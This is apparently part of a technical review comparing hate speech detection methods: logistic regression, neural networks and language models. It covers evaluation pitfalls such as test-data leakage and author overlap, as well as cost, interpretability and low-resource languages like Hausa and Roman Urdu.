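A low score on another dataset is weak evidence against a platform's classifier if that dataset was labelled under a different definition of hate speech. A more relevant test uses a random sample of the platform's recent posts that moderators have labelled under its current policy. Such a sample is expensive because nearly all of the posts will be harmless, so moderators must label many to find enough hate speech.

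### What a sound evaluation requires

To find out whether a score will hold on new posts, researchers should:

1. Set aside the test posts before they choose features, learn embeddings or duplicate rare examples.
2. Keep all of an author's posts on one side of the split, and report how many authors wrote the hateful ones.
3. Test on posts written later than the training posts.
4. Test on a second dataset, and explain how they converted its labels.
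5. Report precision and recall for each class, the share of hateful posts in the test data, and the scores of programs that flag everything or nothing.

A second dataset can also change which method looks best. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) compared fine-tuning a large embedding model with training only a linear classifier on its output, which takes less compute. Training only the classifier scored less than two points below fine-tuning on the original dataset, but up to seven points below on others.

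Some datasets cannot meet these requirements. One account wrote nearly all of the racist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's dataset, so an author-disjoint split puts almost all of them in either the training set or the test set and leaves too few in the other. For other datasets, outsiders cannot make this split without author information from the creators. Davidson and colleagues gave Arango and colleagues the information they needed to group tweets by author, but the HatEval team refused, citing European privacy law and arguing that detection should focus on language rather than users. Arango and colleagues suggest that dataset creators should at least disclose whether a large share of the posts comes from the same people.

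## How do feature-based classifiers compare with neural networks and language models?

A feature-based classifier often comes within a few points of a neural network on posts from the same collection as its training data. In one 2026 test, it scored slightly higher than both a neural network and a recent language model, but the language model did far better on posts from elsewhere.

### The first neural networks

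In *Deep Learning for Hate Speech Detection in Tweets* (2017), Badjatiya and colleagues reported that neural networks beat word and character n-grams by about 18 F1 points on Waseem and Hovy's tweets. Their best system used decision trees to classify each tweet by the average of its word vectors. Averaging discards word order, so the trees had no more access to sentence structure than a bag-of-words classifier.

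Much of the lead came from a leak of test data, which Arango and colleagues corrected. Without the leak, macro-F1 was about what Waseem and Hovy had reported for character n-grams, and recall on sexist tweets fell from 88% to 48%.

The network may still have kept a small lead. Badjatiya and colleagues did not say how they averaged their scores, and an average weighted toward common classes gives the corrected system 80.7. Their n-gram baseline must have scored about 75, but nobody re-ran it on the corrected split.

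Networks of this generation also depended on hateful words. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* reports a test of the corrected network on 946 tweets. The network detected 37 of the 119 hateful tweets that contained a listed hate word and two of the 15 that did not.

van Aken, Risch and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification*, made a more careful comparison. They trained logistic regression and several neural networks on 223,549 Wikipedia comments with six kinds of toxicity labels, and on Davidson and colleagues' tweets. These are the average F1 scores:

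| Model | Wikipedia comments | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, word n-grams | 0.747 | 0.746 |
| Logistic regression, character n-grams | 0.776 | 0.764 |
| Best single neural network | 0.783 | 0.791 |
| Ensemble of the models | 0.791 | 0.793 |

The best network scored 0.7 points higher than character n-grams on the comments and 2.7 points higher on the tweets, but it had the advantage of word vectors learned from a much larger body of text. Logistic regression with character n-grams had the highest F1 of any single model, 0.74, on threats, which were the rarest class, with 689 comments. On hate speech in the tweets it scored about 0.51, compared with 0.49 to 0.54 for the networks. The two kinds of model tended to disagree most on these rare classes, so combining them helped most there.

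### The HatEval contest

HatEval was a 2019 contest to detect hatred of women and immigrants in English and Spanish tweets. *UA at SemEval-2019 Task 5* (Perelló, Tomás and colleagues, 2019) describes an entry that used a linear support vector machine on n-grams of one to three words. For Spanish, discarding rare n-grams cut the number of features from 177,003 to 4,217. The Spanish classifier came second of 40 systems by accuracy (73.6%) and sixth by macro-F1 (72.5), ahead of more complex neural networks. Scores were close, and the organisers' baseline, also a support vector machine, had a macro-F1 of 70.1.

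The same method failed in English. Its macro-F1 was 71.8 on the development tweets, which contestants used to adjust their systems, but 48.0 on the test tweets. Its accuracy on the test tweets was 50%, lower than the 58% from always answering "not hateful". Perelló and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar words were partly responsible. About 65% of the vocabulary in the development tweets also occurred in the training tweets, compared with 55% for the test tweets.

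Averaged word embeddings did better, because a word missing from the training tweets can still have a vector close to that of a familiar word. Used alone, they scored 56.9 on the English test. That would have placed third, so nearly all the other English entries must have done badly too. In *HATEMINER at SemEval-2019 Task 5*, Chakravartula (2019) compared several kinds of embeddings and classification algorithms for English before submitting naive Bayes.

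### GPT-6 against 5,000 labelled posts

In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos compared trained classifiers with language models that follow written instructions. The trained classifiers included logistic regression on word and character n-grams with TF-IDF weighting, and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The language models included OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers also tested six "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of answers to a written question. The language models and decision models received a definition of hate speech but no labelled examples.

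For one test, the researchers trained the classifiers on 5,000 HateXplain posts and had every model sort another 1,000 into hate speech, offensive and normal. These are the F1 scores:

| Model | Hate speech | Offensive | Normal | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | 0.737 | 0.473 | 0.706 | 0.639 |
| DistilBERT | 0.722 | 0.448 | 0.717 | 0.629 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.694 | 0.448 | 0.671 | 0.604 |
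| Laya, the best decision model | 0.703 | 0.316 | 0.692 | 0.570 |

The one-point difference between the trained classifiers on 1,000 posts is too small to rank them. All four models performed worst on offensive posts, and GPT-6 Sol labelled 42% of these as hate speech.

The order reversed on HateCheck, the set of short sentences written to test particular abilities. GPT-6 Sol reached a macro-F1 of 0.976 at separating hateful sentences from the rest. DistilBERT scored 0.334 after training on HateXplain and 0.273 after training on MHS, a collection of comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. It had scored between 0.80 and 0.82 on new posts from its own training collections, up to 54 points higher. A program that flagged nothing would score 0.24 on HateCheck, so the MHS version missed nearly all the hateful sentences.

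Logistic regression transferred badly too. Both trained classifiers scored below every decision model on HateCheck when they were trained on HateXplain or MHS, and the weakest decision model scored only 0.483. DistilBERT did much better (0.845) after training on Dynamic, a collection of texts that people wrote to fool hate speech classifiers. Those texts resemble HateCheck's sentences more than ordinary posts do.

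These results are compatible because the tests measure different things. A high score on HateXplain requires agreement with the crowd workers who labelled it, and they often disagreed with each other about whether a post was hateful or offensive. The 5,000 labelled posts contain a lot of information about how those workers usually distinguished the two. GPT-6 Sol had only a definition, which may not have been the one the workers used. HateXplain's instructions are unpublished, so Paschalides and colleagues used Davidson and colleagues' definition instead.

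HateCheck's sentences have clear labels, so classifying them requires interpreting their meaning but not learning particular annotators' habits. That suits GPT-6 Sol better than a classifier that adds up word weights.

The other two datasets fit this explanation. On MHS, DistilBERT scored at least 0.80 after training on the same collection, while GPT-6 Sol scored 0.682. On Dynamic, GPT-6 Sol scored 0.897 and DistilBERT 0.803, even though DistilBERT had trained on Dynamic and GPT-6 Sol had not been adapted to it.

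GPT-6 Sol's HateCheck score could overstate how well it detects hate speech in real posts, because the test has been public for years and the model may have seen it in training. But the researchers turned off the model's reasoning, which may have lowered its scores on every dataset.

Giving a model the right definition does not reliably substitute for labelled examples. Paschalides and colleagues ran the decision models and one moderation model with and without each dataset's definition. Adding the definition significantly improved agreement with the labels in 8 of 28 comparisons and significantly reduced it in another 8.

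### When every model trains on the same posts

Nge, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation*, trained all their models on the same data, including the language models. Their feature-based classifier used Delta TF-IDF, a weighting that favours words whose frequency differs between hateful and harmless posts, not simply rare words. These are the macro-F1 scores before any changes to the training data:

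| Data | Delta TF-IDF | RoBERTa | Gemma-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab and Reddit posts | 0.874 | 0.902 | 0.842 | 0.912 |
| Stormfront sentences | 0.558 | 0.811 | 0.733 | 0.815 |
| ElSherief and colleagues' implicit hate | 0.412 | 0.480 | 0.490 | 0.483 |
| All three merged | 0.777 | 0.856 | 0.804 | 0.863 |

RoBERTa is a neural network similar to BERT, with 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Gemma-7B is an openly available language model from Google, and gpt-oss-20b is one from OpenAI with 20 billion parameters. On the Gab and Reddit posts, Delta TF-IDF scored higher than Gemma-7B and less than four points lower than gpt-oss-20b.

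Delta TF-IDF's threshold for labelling a sentence hateful was probably far too high, which would explain the 26-point gap on Stormfront more simply than a failure to capture the sentences' meaning. Only 11% of the sentences are hateful, and the published accuracy and macro-F1 imply that Delta TF-IDF found about one in ten of those. Yet its AUC was 0.82, so it usually scored hateful sentences higher than harmless ones, and lowering the threshold would have closed some of the gap. De Gibert and colleagues' experiment supports this explanation, since their bag of words came close to a neural network on balanced sets of Stormfront sentences.

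The scores on implicit hate are harder to explain. Delta TF-IDF's AUC was 0.31, worse than guessing, because it usually ranked hateful tweets below harmless ones. Yet ElSherief and colleagues' own support vector machine had clearly done better than flagging every tweet. Something may therefore have gone wrong with the labels or the evaluation, so these scores can't be taken simply as a measure of how difficult implicit hate is to detect.

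### Is 98.2% accuracy real?

Nge and colleagues then tried data augmentation, mainly to increase the number of hateful examples. This technique creates altered copies of training posts by replacing words with synonyms, introducing typing errors or paraphrasing. On Stormfront, Delta TF-IDF's accuracy rose from 89.7% to 98.2% and its macro-F1 from 0.558 to 0.982. They conclude that augmentation greatly benefits traditional classifiers.

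The published scores are hard to explain unless altered copies of posts entered the test data, although the paper states that augmentation applied only to training data. With augmentation, Delta TF-IDF's accuracy equals its macro-F1 to three decimal places on all four datasets, as one would expect if half the test posts were hateful. If only 11% were, an accuracy of 98.2% would normally go with a macro-F1 of about 0.95.

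Balancing Stormfront requires about eight versions of each hateful sentence. If the program created them before dividing the data into ten folds, almost every hateful test sentence would have a near-copy in the training folds. The classifier could then label the sentence correctly just by recognising it, much as Agrawal and Awekar's network could recognise repeated tweets.

The other models' results support the same conclusion. After augmentation, macro-F1 on Stormfront fell from 0.815 to 0.753 for gpt-oss-20b and fell slightly for DistilBERT. Their accuracy remained well above their macro-F1, as expected on unbalanced data, so they were apparently tested on the original class mixture. Delta TF-IDF's 98.2% is therefore not comparable with their scores and is poor evidence that it would do as well on new posts.

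### Cost and speed

Paschalides and colleagues timed the models on HateCheck's sentences, one at a time. The costs below are the charges they recorded, scaled to a million posts.

| Model | Median time per post | Charge per million posts |
|---|---|---|
| Laya, on the researchers' own server | 48 ms | None |
| Jev, a commercial decision model | 336 ms | $33 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 844 ms | $120 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1,426 ms | $1,177 |

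At these rates, a platform with 100 million short posts a day would pay about $118,000 a day for GPT-6 Sol and $3,300 for Jev, which scored only 1.6 points lower on HateCheck. Laya also costs money for hardware and electricity, but the researchers did not estimate how much.

They did not time logistic regression, but it needs far less arithmetic. Scoring a 50-character tweet by its short character strings takes at most about 200 multiplications and additions, while RoBERTa performs tens of millions for each word. An ordinary processor can run logistic regression and, as in *Baszta*, train it in seconds.

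A platform can also combine a cheap model with an expensive one. Paschalides and colleagues kept most of Laya's decisions but sent the 20% with the lowest confidence to GPT-6 Sol. This raised macro-F1 from 0.658 to 0.729 on Dynamic, from 0.696 to 0.721 on MHS and from 0.730 to 0.763 on HateXplain, for about a fifth of GPT-6 Sol's usual cost.

Logistic regression could take Laya's place, but it may give a post such as "Send them all back home" a very low score. The system would then confidently classify the post as not hateful and never send it to the language model.

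Simple models are still used where speed matters. *A microservices-based endpoint monitoring platform with predictive NLP models for real-time security* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which naive Bayes did slightly better than the other models tested. The models sometimes flagged harmless sentences written entirely in capitals and missed some posts with little-known insults or many special characters.

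### Reading the model

Anyone with access to a logistic regression model can list the features in a post, look up their weights and reproduce the score exactly. This is how researchers discovered that classifiers treated "Islam" as evidence of racism. If a user appeals a decision, a moderator can see which words caused it.

A list of features and their weights may not be a satisfying explanation, however. If a post's appeal failed because of the weight on the letter "e", the list shows a moderator how the model decided but gives no reason to accept the decision. Models with millions of character strings are also too large to check by hand, so people usually inspect only the highest weights.

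Language models can explain their decisions in ordinary sentences, but those explanations are further output, not a record of the model's calculations. A decision is easier to check if the designer splits it into questions, such as whether a post targets a group and whether it is abusive, and combines the answers with a fixed rule, because the answers show which condition decided the result. Paschalides and colleagues tested this in 30 comparisons on ordinary datasets and Dynamic. Splitting the decision significantly improved macro-F1 in 6 of them and lowered it in 11. They warn that the answers may be wrong and that platforms should not treat them as verified reasons for punishing a user.

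Girón and colleagues' decision tree has the same limit. A reader can see how the answers lead to the label, but not how the language model arrived at those answers.

### Languages with few labelled posts

Simple classifiers remain common in languages with little labelled text, such as Hausa, which tens of millions of people in West Africa speak. In *Hausa Hate Speech Detection Using Logistic Regression*, Sulaiman and Ahmad (2026) trained a logistic regression classifier on TF-IDF features from 6,644 Hausa tweets and reported 94% accuracy and an F1 of 93%.

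The tweets came from *AfriHate* (2025), a collection in 15 African languages. Only 343 of the Hausa tweets are hateful, while 2,336 are abusive and 3,965 neutral. Sulaiman and Ahmad merged the hateful and abusive tweets into one positive class, so their classifier mainly detects abuse. With these proportions, it could find every abusive tweet, miss every hateful one, and still have a recall of 87%. In their test data, 642 of the 1,329 tweets (48%) are positive, compared with 40% in the whole corpus, although their method should have preserved the proportion.

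*AfriHate* kept the three classes separate. A neural network pre-trained on African languages had a macro-F1 of 81.5 on Hausa after training on the labelled tweets. GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, scored 59.4 with 20 examples in its prompt, and only 40.8 on the hate class. These scores are not comparable with Sulaiman and Ahmad's 93%, because separating hate from abuse is harder than detecting either. Newer language models may also be better at Hausa.

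Labelled data helped less when it contained very little hate speech. The Yoruba dataset has 150 hateful tweets, and the network's F1 for that class was 6.9, compared with 53.0 for GPT-4o. A language model may therefore be the better choice for a rare class, even in a language where it does worse overall.

Roman Urdu, which is Urdu written in Latin letters, has no standard spelling. *Hate Speech Detection in Roman Urdu* (2021) reports that logistic regression on word counts was best at separating neutral comments from hostile ones. It beat a neural network, possibly because the network had overfitted the training data.

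*Efficient Adaptation of LLMs for Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (Zubair, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) reports different results on a larger dataset of 72,771 Roman Urdu comments, 18% of which were toxic. Without training on the comments, the best model, Mistral-7B, had an F1 of 0.56. Multilingual BERT had an accuracy of 18%, the same as if it had flagged every comment as toxic. BERT cannot classify comments until its final layer is trained, so this score is weak evidence of how well it models Urdu.

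After training, Mistral-7B scored 0.94, compared with 0.86 for an earlier combination of models on the same corpus. Zubair and colleagues made training less demanding by adjusting only about seven million of the model's parameters, but they still needed a powerful graphics processor and about 44,000 labelled comments. Few languages have that many labelled comments available. A team with 5,000 comments and an ordinary computer can still train a logistic regression classifier.
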